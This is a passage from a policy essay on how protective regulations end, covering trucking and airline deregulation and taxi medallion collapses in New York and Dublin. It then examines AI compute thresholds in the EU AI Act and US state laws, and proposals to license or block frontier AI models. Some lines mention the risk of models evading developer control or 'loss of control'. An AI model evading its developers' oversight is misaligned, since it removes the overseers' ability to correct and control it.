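| Who must act to keep the rule | Its supporters, who must pass a renewal | Nobody |
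| Who must act to end it | Nobody, if opponents can block renewal | Its critics, who must pass a repeal |
| What happens if everyone is busy | The rule ends, unless money keeps flowing anyway | The rule continues, and the review may be late |
| Who usually evaluates it | Legislative staff or a commission, if the law provides for one | Often the body that runs the rule |

The evidence on review clauses is thinner and not very encouraging. Since 1980, American agencies have had ten years from issuing a regulation to review it if it significantly affects many small businesses. Government auditors have found that agencies interpreted this duty very differently and that some carried out few reviews. An agency that wrote a rule and hired people to enforce it has obvious reasons to delay the review or judge the rule favorably.

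Giving the review to someone else probably helps, as it did in Colorado, where the funeral reviewers worked for the state, not the trade. A review clause with an independent evaluator might produce equally frank advice, but a rule's critics would still have to get a repeal through a legislature that took no action in four years on most of the 98 issues.

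## Rules that fell: airlines, trucking and taxis

Legislatures sometimes take protection away from organised groups. Between 1978 and 1980 Congress removed most of the economic controls on American airlines and trucking, although companies and unions in both industries fought to keep them. In Dublin and New York, taxi owners who had mortgaged their homes to buy licences later saw the licences lose most of their value. Olson's and Tullock's reasoning implies that all of these protections should have been very hard to remove.

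### How the controls worked

From 1938 an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to change a fare, a route or its ownership. The Transportation Research Board notes that approval could take many months and sometimes years. In four decades the CAB never let a new company join the major national airlines. The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines for similar trips.

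Congress put trucking under federal control in 1935 and assigned it to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railroads. Before then, according to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, anyone could start a trucking business, and thousands of small operators were cutting their rates until they made little or no profit. The railroads were losing freight to them and lobbied for trucking to be regulated.

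Econlib describes how the system kept newcomers out. Truckers already in business received a certificate if they could document their earlier service. A new firm had to show that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object. Even if nobody offered that service yet, an existing carrier could usually defeat the application by saying it would like to provide it. Truckers also had to file their prices 30 days in advance, which gave competitors time to protest, and from 1948 they could legally set prices together.

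Each certificate covered particular goods on particular routes. If a firm with the right to carry freight from Cleveland to Buffalo bought the right to carry it from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, it had to take freight from Cleveland to Pittsburgh through Buffalo, far out of its way. Shipping cooked poultry, which the ICC regulated, cost nearly 50 percent more than shipping unregulated fresh poultry.

### What a trucking certificate was worth

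Most firms that wanted to enter a market had to buy another carrier's rights. Kafoglis, in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking*, examined 43 such sales between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid about $777,000 in total, held the rights for ten years on average, and sold them for $3.8 million. In 1976 one bankrupt carrier's rights, recorded in its accounts at $976,000, sold at auction for $20.6 million. Kafoglis attributed the prices to capitalisation, as Tullock had for taxi medallions.

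Moore (1983), in *Rail and Truck Reform*, followed the average price of these rights as the controls loosened.

| Year | Sales in the sample | Average price, in 1982 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | $398,000 |
| 1976 | 17 | $579,000 |
| 1977 | 28 | $531,000 |
| 1978 | 25 | $370,000 |
| 1979 | 24 | $55,000 |
| 1982 | 2 | $15,000 |

The rights varied a lot in size, so the smaller changes from year to year mean little. But the fall of about 85 percent in 1979 is much too large for differences in size to explain, and it came a year before Congress changed the law.

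### The regulators moved first

Senator Edward Kennedy began the campaign against airline regulation with hearings in 1974. According to Reason's *The Curious Politics of Deregulation*, a lobbyist for the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, suggested that Kennedy had chosen airlines because their defenders were weaker than trucking's. According to the Hoover Institution, economists had already worked out the case for reform, some of the CAB's own staff agreed with it, and the industry was divided. United, the largest airline, eventually supported deregulation.

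President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the CAB in 1977. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (Kahn, 1986), he recalls planning to move gradually, partly because the airlines had lived in a "protectionist hothouse" for forty years. Within months he had decided that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved. In October 1978 Congress passed a law that phased out the controls and set a date for closing the CAB, which closed on schedule at the end of 1984.

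In trucking, Presidents Ford and Carter appointed ICC commissioners who favoured competition. The commission began granting most applications without asking newcomers to prove that existing carriers could not do the work. Rose (1988), in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, describes how the Teamsters and the established carriers fought back at hearings, in court and in Congress. But the carriers' trade association was split, because some members wanted looser rules for their own businesses. Consumer groups, independent truckers who wanted to enter the market, and large shippers such as Sears and DuPont supported deregulation. The large shippers spent so much on freight that they, like the carriers, had a concentrated interest in the outcome.

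By October 1979 Howard Cannon, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was warning the ICC that Congress "was mad as hell" about how far the commission had gone. He promised a bill by the following June if the commissioners would hold off on further changes. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 wrote most of the ICC's changes into law but limited further ones. Incumbent trucking companies had lost the advantage that existing policy usually gives, because the ICC would keep letting competitors in if Congress did nothing.

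### Had the rents already gone?

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk asked how a scattered public interest had beaten industries and unions, and why the regulatory agencies had led deregulation. According to McDonnell's summary of their answer in *What caused airline deregulation*, politicians exposed the agencies' protectionism, and reformers appointed to run the agencies used economists' research to loosen the rules. The results then helped persuade Congress to change the law.

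The economist Sam Peltzman replied in 1989 that Stigler's theory could explain deregulation too, because an industry will stop defending a rule that no longer pays. Baily's *Summary of the Papers* (1989) sets out the evidence. Until the late 1960s, regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the airlines and their employees. But the airlines competed by adding flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. By 1978, in Peltzman's view, the companies had little left to defend. Railroads fit the theory even better, because regulation had become unprofitable for them by the early 1970s and they asked Congress to end it.

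Trucking does not fit the explanation that rents disappeared before the rules fell, as Peltzman accepted. Union drivers earned a premium of more than 30 percent, and it was growing. Buyers were also paying half a million dollars for a certificate in 1977, which they would not have done if the rents had already disappeared. Some of that money bought a more direct route rather than protection from competitors, but the owner stood to lose that value too once anyone could get permission to drive the route.

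The economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed Peltzman's airline evidence as well, arguing that the benefits of regulation were rising when it ended. They pointed out that railroads had lost money for years before Congress acted, so shrinking rents do not explain the timing. Peltzman's account probably explains why the railroads wanted reform and why some airlines resisted only weakly. Derthick and Quirk's account explains trucking much better, as well as why so much happened within a few years of new people taking over the agencies.

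Rose reports that the shares of 32 trucking carriers lost more than $872 million in value, and that union drivers' pay advantage over non-union drivers fell from about 50 percent to 27 percent. Congress gave the owners no cash, but a 1981 tax law let them deduct, over five years, what they had paid for their certificates. This helped recent buyers most and gave nothing to firms that had received their certificates free in 1935. Airline workers did worse, because Congress never funded the payments that the 1978 act had promised to many who lost their jobs to deregulation.

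### New York's medallions

In 1937, when too many taxis were competing for too few passengers, New York City limited the number of medallions. The total stayed at about 11,800 from the 1940s until 1996, when the city began auctioning a few more. By 2013 some were selling for more than a million dollars.

Only a medallion taxi could pick up passengers who hailed it on the street in the busiest parts of the city. Cars that passengers booked in advance belonged to a separate "for-hire" category, which had lighter rules and no limit on numbers. The distinction protected medallion owners as long as hailing a taxi was quicker than telephoning for a car. When Uber made booking almost as quick as hailing, its drivers could compete for the same passengers under the for-hire rules, without any repeal of the medallion law.

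The city was still selling medallions as this happened. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes a February 2014 auction of 168 medallions, with a minimum bid of $650,000 and winning bids between about $805,000 and $965,000. One winner, a driver from Bangladesh who bought a medallion with a partner for $910,013, expected it to pay for his retirement. By December, 58 buyers from the recent auctions had backed out of their purchases. By March 2015, Uber had more cars in the city than there were medallion taxis, and that November some owners told a court that the medallion market was "frozen". By 2018, many medallions were selling for less than $200,000.

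Lending, as well as competition from Uber, contributed to the collapse in medallion prices. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that lenders had pushed prices far above what a taxi's earnings could justify by offering drivers large loans with little money down and interest-only payments. The city had advertised medallions as a safe investment while earning hundreds of millions of dollars from selling and taxing them. Many drivers owed more than half a million dollars when prices collapsed, and several in financial trouble killed themselves in 2018. Some of the credit unions that specialised in these loans also failed, and a federal insurance fund had to cover much of the loss.

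Owners in several cities sued for compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property by letting Uber in. Wyman found that courts had rejected every claim they had decided by early 2017. She sees no general economic case for paying the owners but thinks fairness might justify helping some. She thinks any help should be money, not continued protection from competition.

New York eventually did something similar. In 2021 it offered grants of $20,000 to help restructure each loan, which drivers said was far too little. After a hunger strike that November, the city and the largest lender agreed to cut eligible loans to $200,000, with the lender writing off the rest. The city paid $30,000 of the $200,000 and guaranteed the other $170,000. Owners who had already paid off their medallions got nothing for the lost value.

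The medallion limit is still law, and in August 2018 the city also stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences. That gave Uber drivers who already had a licence a reason to oppose issuing more.

### Dublin opens its market overnight

Dublin's limit on taxi numbers dated from 1978, when taxi owners blockaded streets to demand one. Barrett, an economist who favours deregulation, reports in *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation* that the city had 1,800 taxis that year and only 2,722 in 2000, after a long economic boom. The price of a licence rose from €4,400 in 1980 to €114,000. About 1,500 drivers had no licence of their own and rented one.

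The government planned to add taxis by giving nearly every licence holder a second licence and issuing 500 to outsiders. The second licence would have partly compensated holders for the fall in licence prices. Four drivers of hackneys, private cars that customers book by phone, challenged the plan. In October 2000 the High Court ruled that the minister could not limit taxi numbers to protect existing holders. The government opened the market the next month, charging about €6,300 for a licence, and two years later Dublin had 8,609 taxis. The share of people who waited less than five minutes for a taxi rose from 25 percent in 1997 to 48 percent in 2001.

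At these prices, Dublin's licences lost about €290 million in value. Some owners had bought theirs as late as August 2000, according to The Irish Times' *Drivers sue State over ‘disastrous’ liberalisation of taxi licensing regime*. The courts held that a licence came with an implied condition that the law might change, and Barrett compares the buyers to gamblers who had bet that it never would. But members of parliament pointed out in the Oireachtas' *Taxi Hardship Panel* (2004) that the state had taxed inherited licences as valuable property.

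The government refused to pay for lost licence values, saying this would set a dangerous precedent for opening other industries. It gave owners tax relief on the purchase price, as Congress had done for truckers, and made hardship payments of €3,000 to €15,000. These totalled €17.4 million for 1,517 people, according to the Oireachtas (2008), or about €11,500 each. One deputy complained that a driver who had paid €127 for a wheelchair-taxi licence could claim more than one who had paid €100,000 for an ordinary licence. More than 1,100 drivers also sued for damages. In March 2023, more than twenty years after the first driver sued, the Court of Appeal dismissed the test cases, according to The Irish Times' *Appeal court dismisses taxi drivers claims business value was wiped out* (2023).

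Consultants had recommended adding 350 licences a year for ten years before opening the market fully. Barrett objects that a slow opening creates more licence holders every year, who would all want to stop the next step. Kahn's experience at the CAB also supports moving quickly. But a quick opening is hardest on people who bought licences just before the change.

Ireland has restricted entry again since 2010 by issuing new taxi licences only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. But a 2013 law stops holders from selling their licences, so no future driver will go into debt to buy an existing one, though drivers may still want to keep newcomers out.

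### How protection ended, and who paid

| Case | What ended or bypassed the protection | Who lost most | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | The CAB loosened its rules, then Congress acted | Workers and weaker airlines | Promised payments that never came |
| Trucking | The ICC loosened its rules, then Congress acted | Certificate owners and union drivers | Tax deductions for owners |
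| New York taxis | Apps entered under for-hire rules | Recent buyers and their lenders | Debt relief, seven years after prices began to fall |
| Dublin taxis | Hackney drivers won in court | Recent buyers | Tax relief and small hardship payments |

In each of these cases, a regulator, a court or a new technology had weakened the defenders' position before the rule fell, so the outcome was never decided by a straightforward vote on whether to keep it. The reformers did not need the permit holders' consent, and nobody bought the holders out beforehand, unlike the holders of peanut and tobacco quotas, whom Congress bought out. Late buyers and employees bore most of the losses, while those who had sold their permits at the top of the market kept the money.

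These cases are famous because the protection ended, just as the Jones Act is famous because it survived, so they cannot show how often protected industries lose. Trucking within individual states gives a more balanced picture. Florida's controls lapsed in 1980 under its sunset law, and Rose cites a study that found truck rates there fell by 15 percent. Most states kept strict controls into the 1990s, and Congress overrode them starting in 1995. Reformers in those states had failed to remove the controls for more than a decade, even though they could cite the same economic research and the federal example.

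## AI compute thresholds: who can change the number

Trucking certificates and taxi licences belonged to people who lost money when the rules changed. Nobody owns a compute threshold, which is only a number in a law, so it may be easier to change. It will also need changing more often than most rules, because AI developers use more computation every year and get more out of each unit of it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have put such a number into law, but they differ in who can revise it.

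### Four laws and two numbers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The current text of *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate and stress-test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, according to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

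A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users and access to tools as possible grounds. The threshold is therefore a starting assumption, and officials can make exceptions for individual models without changing it.

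The three American states use 10^26, ten times as much, and treat it as a firm boundary. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than that amount of compute. A model trained with slightly less falls outside the law, however capable it is. The developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

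New York's RAISE Act originally used computation to decide which developers counted as large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced that with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July, uses the same two numbers and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated their laws.

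| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Who can change the number | European Commission | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Who studies whether to change it | The Commission's AI Office | Department of Technology | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
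| First report with recommendations | No fixed date | By January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |

None of the four laws fixes a direction, so the number could go up or down. If nobody acts, it stays where it is.

### Who can revise them

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law and does not reopen the AI Act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments in the Council object within a few months. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no deadline for that decision.

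An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a State Assembly committee. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, that power had been removed, and the Department of Technology could only advise the legislature. The final law requires the department to send recommendations every year. The department must also follow any federal definition, as far as it fits the state law's purpose, so a federal threshold could influence California's even without overriding it.

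New York's new office has more power than California's department, but it probably cannot change the compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting requirements. An agency normally cannot rewrite a statutory definition, so the office can ask more of the companies the law already covers but cannot change which companies it covers. The FCC's forbearance power, by contrast, only lets the agency remove duties.

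The yearly reports are a kind of review clause. California's has the advantage of an outside reviewer, the Department of Technology, which neither receives the incident reports nor brings the lawsuits. In New York and Illinois, the body that administers the law also recommends changes to it.

A state that changed its number alone would also lose the benefit of matching the others. A developer can now use one calculation to find out whether its model falls under all three laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Michigan and Massachusetts have broadly similar bills, and each state that copies the definition makes it more awkward for any one state to change its number. This is closer to what Pierson called lock-in than to entrenchment, because it doesn't require a group that profits from the number 10^26. The pressure to match can be strong. New York rewrote its test to match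 California's before its own law had taken effect.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a company's largest training run uses C operations today, and its largest run grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it will use C × g^t. The run reaches a threshold T when the two are equal, which gives

t = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the compute used in companies' largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a company whose largest run is now 10^25 operations will reach the American threshold of 10^26 in about 1.7 years. A company now at 10^24 will take 3.3 years. If compute only doubles each year, the two companies will take 3.3 and 6.6 years.

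At the faster rate, the largest training runs would therefore grow tenfold, the difference between the European and American thresholds, in less than two years. A threshold raised tenfold would need raising again after the same interval. Legislatures are poorly suited to revising laws that often. Policy on most of the lobbying issues that Baumgartner followed had not changed after four years, and in that time fourfold growth a year would make the largest runs 256 times bigger.

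European lawmakers chose the 10^25 threshold with the technology of 2023 in mind, to single out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The threshold will soon cover a much larger group although no one voted to widen it, much as parity prices made farm law more and more demanding while the formula stayed the same.

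The state laws partly protect against this because a small company that crosses 10^26 still avoids most of the duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The revenue figure is also fixed, but it goes out of date much more slowly. At 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years.

### When computation is a poor guide to capability

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, but the models that fall below it also become more capable. If algorithms keep improving at the rate given in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, after five years a developer would need only about a hundredth of the computation for the same result. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations could then match one that would have needed 10^28 when the law passed.

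How the threshold should change depends on its purpose. If training runs grow fourfold every year, a legislature would have to multiply the number by four every year to keep covering only the leading developers. It would have to divide the number by about 2.5 every year to keep covering every model above a given capability. Article 51 mentions both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to revise the threshold, but these can justify opposite changes.

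People who worry most about dangerous uses have a good argument for lowering the threshold, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. But once many such models are freely available, making one more developer publish a safety plan may achieve little. A lower threshold would also cover universities and small companies, whose models are mostly harmless.

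Current laws tend to cover the leading developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law might then be necessary.

Computation has also shifted from training models to running them. Developers can get better answers by giving a finished model more time to try several approaches to a problem and check its results. The state laws count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so they include much of the computation used to teach a model to reason. They do not count the computation a model uses when answering.

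Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then has it attempt every hard question a hundred times and choose the best answer. Its answers may be as good as a much larger model's, but the developer stays outside all three state laws. The definitions also don't mention training a small model on the output of a large one, even though the small model can gain much of the larger model's ability with far less training of its own.

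The EU can deal with such cases more easily because the Commission can consider a model's capabilities directly. But it must first know that the model exists and gather enough evidence to defend its decision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February ranked work on the criteria for systemic risk among the year's lower priorities. If the Commission rarely uses its power to judge models by their capabilities, 10^25 will be a firm boundary in practice in Europe too.

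### How adaptable is the AI Act?

The same note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In July the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, came into force without changing the 10^25 threshold.

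The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel thinks that EU digital law is generally bad at responding to change. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, judged eight laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024 against 14 criteria, which fall into four groups:

- how regulators find out what a law is doing: a duty to collect data, live monitoring, and data that computers can process
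- what prompts a revision: defined indicators, a timetable, and whether the review is compulsory
- what can change: the legal method, the areas open to secondary law, whether core definitions can change, and whether rules can become looser as well as stricter
- who takes part: a body that proposes changes, the institutions that can start a revision, public consultation, and a study of likely effects

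About three-quarters of the laws require some data to be collected on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires live monitoring. Reviews usually come every three to five years. In six of the eight laws, phrases such as "where appropriate" make a seemingly compulsory review optional. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision.

The AI Act provides for revision better than most laws do. It has annual reviews for prohibited and high-risk uses, and an AI Board of national representatives that can recommend amendments. The Commission can alter the annexes by delegated act, but changing the definition of an "AI system" would take a new law. Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall, so Schrepel's further claim that the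 Commission can only add uses seems to be mistaken.

Schrepel recommends keeping rights and liability rules in the main statute while letting technical details, including compute limits, be changed through secondary law. Article 51 already allows the compute threshold to be changed this way, which makes it a useful test of the advice. So far, that power has not led to a change in the threshold.

Schrepel also proposes requiring officials to review a rule when a measurable event occurs, which might help more. The AI Act could, for example, give the Commission six months after the thirtieth model passes the threshold to decide whether to change it. The Commission could still keep the number, but it would have to say why. Schrepel would let national authorities and other bodies start a review too.

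Frequent changes would also cause problems, because developers plan large training runs well in advance and need to know which rules will apply. California's law asks the Department of Technology to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A threshold that moved every few months would be hard to apply before training. Companies can also lobby officials who have delegated power to change a threshold, usually with less public attention than a bill would attract.

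Schrepel's scores describe what the laws allow, not how often regulators have used their powers, and most of these laws are too new to have had a full review. The scores are good evidence that the EU has few automatic triggers, but it is too early to say that its laws will not adapt.

### ChatGPT and the code of practice

Schrepel and other critics often cite how ChatGPT disrupted the drafting of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model could do both jobs and thousands of others, so it did not fit the scheme. Negotiators had to add a new chapter, which included the compute threshold.

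Uuk replies that the EU adapted rather well. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk where Uuk heads European policy, pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Slovenia raised the subject that November while chairing the Council, and France proposed separate treatment for these models in 2022. Parliament proposed its own tiered rules in June 2023 and reached a compromise with the Council that December.

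Uuk helped shape these provisions and so has a stake in defending them, but the dates show that lawmakers noticed the problem early and responded. They were still writing the law at the time, so the negotiators had to agree on a text anyway, and no company had spent money on complying with it. Once a law is in force, somebody has to restart the process to change it, and people who have adapted to the old version may object. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how easily the Act can be changed now.

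The code of practice is Uuk's better example. Lawmakers left detailed safety procedures out of the Act and told the AI Office to organise a voluntary code that developers could follow to show compliance. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, and the AI Office published the code in July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

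The code lets the EU update what it expects from developers as testing methods improve, without a vote in Parliament. The code cannot change which models the duties apply to, because the Act sets the threshold. Signing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a new version can refuse and try to prove compliance another way. Companies that have built their procedures around the current code may resist a revision, as Coate and Morris would predict, though rewriting a testing procedure costs much less than replacing an American-built tanker.

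### Who would defend the number?

A company below a threshold saves the cost of complying. Suppose that cost is $2 million a year. If the company could avoid it forever, the exemption would be worth $40 million at a 5 percent discount rate. But a company whose compute starts at a tenth of the threshold and quadruples every year will cross it in 1.7 years, so its exemption is worth only a little over $3 million. The company also can't sell the exemption, so there are no later buyers who borrowed money to pay for it.

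The exemption is worth more to a company that plans to stay small. As algorithms improve, it could build a good business on models just under the threshold, and would then have a strong reason to oppose lowering it. In Europe, developers who release their models under open-source licences have a particular interest in raising the threshold. Uuk notes that below it they only have to follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. Above it they lose this lighter treatment and also take on all the duties for systemic risk.

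Companies above the threshold gain less than taxi medallion holders do, because any number of developers can pass 10^26 if they can afford the computation and paperwork. The large developers might still like their rivals to face the same costs. In New York and Illinois, they have a further small reason to want more companies covered, because covered companies share the cost of running the law. If an office costs $10 million a year and the companies split it equally, each pays $2 million when the law covers five companies and $1 million when it covers ten. A company with more than $500 million in revenue has little reason to fight over either sum.

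The people paid to carry out the duties may care more. Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, which creates a business that depends on the law, as compulsory training did for beauty schools. Auditors and compliance staff would want to keep the duties and would probably welcome a threshold that brought in more clients, but they would be equally happy to replace 10^26 with a different test that covered the same companies. Cloud providers have little at stake so far because the thresholds rely on developers' own figures. That could change if a later law required them to report customers' large training runs and they built expensive systems to do it.

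These interests are weaker and more divided than those behind the Jones Act or the tobacco quotas. Some want the number to rise and others want it to fall, unlike a group of owners who all want it left alone. If 10^26 is still in state law in ten years, it will more likely be because legislators were busy, nobody could agree on a replacement, or no state wanted to move first.

The duties attached to the number could be different. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. Officials do not judge whether the model is safe, so this is closer to registration than to licensing. But Carollo and colleagues found that light rules of this kind for occupations have often become stricter.

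## AI licensing and approval before release

Several proposals would go further than the state disclosure laws by giving officials or outside experts a role in deciding whether a frontier model is safe. People tend to call them all "licensing", although some require permission for the company, some for the model and some for the people who test it.

### Four kinds of permission

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have needed a developer licence from a new independent oversight body. Congress never passed the framework, which would have required licence holders to test their models before release, manage the models' risks and report incidents.

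Under model approval, a regulator authorizes each product separately. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar system in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), in which an agency would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

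Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, also uses the FAA as a model for AI regulation. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes mandatory testing by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The comparison with aircraft is only approximate, because the FAA must approve an aircraft design before it can enter service, whereas Amodei's proposal would let the government "block or deter" an AI model that testing has shown to be too risky.

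A government can have the power to block AI models without requiring companies to get approval before release. The main example in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it would let the secretary of commerce order a company to suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA, another tracker.

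The same bill also uses private certification, in which licensed outside experts judge developers, who need no licence themselves. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that a Commerce Department official would license "independent verification organizations". Each very large developer would have to retain one to assess continually whether its safety measures were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

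When officials are slow, a licensing or approval requirement keeps new products off the market, while a power to block lets them through. The Civil Aeronautics Board sometimes took years to decide an application. AI companies release new models every few months, so even a one-year delay could make a newcomer's product obsolete before its release.

The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

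### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The spending test would close a gap in those laws, which exempt a start-up from their full duties if it spends $2 billion a year on research but has no sales.

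The framework would adjust the $500 million for inflation and have an agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a test of capabilities may make sense later, if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to start using a qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models and publish its own review.

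The framework offers lawmakers several options for the power to block models. An agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

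To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second safeguard, the agency could block a model as dangerous only if someone at the company or the evaluator had already concluded that it was.

### Starting light

Anthropic says lawmakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" of enforcement and revisit it as AI advances and more qualified evaluators become available. One reason is that hardly anyone is qualified to do the evaluations yet. Another, from Amodei's essay, is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, expecting the evidence they produced to help lawmakers write better-targeted rules later.

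This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct, and Amodei mentions the dilemma by name. But this approach works only if somebody can tighten the rules later, and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have made that difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes the bill's test for blocking a model. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

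Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that under the draft bill the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. New federal laws are hard to pass, so light initial rules could easily have become permanent.

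Anthropic told reporters that the draft represented its June framework. The draft included the framework's option of going to court but left out licensing for evaluators, which the framework had suggested exploring. After the criticism, an Anthropic official said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

### Amodei's five principles

In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements of a federal law:

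1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or the private testers they license would test every frontier model. The government could block releases, and also training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
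4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

These go further than the June framework, which focused on deployment and set no speed limits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That position is hard to reconcile with the October draft.

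The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three principles but thinks the waiting period is too short. His group's model suggests the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also doubts that any administrative process can avoid disputed judgements about which models to block, because risk assessment is still immature. He would still give the government that power, because he thinks trusting the companies is worse.

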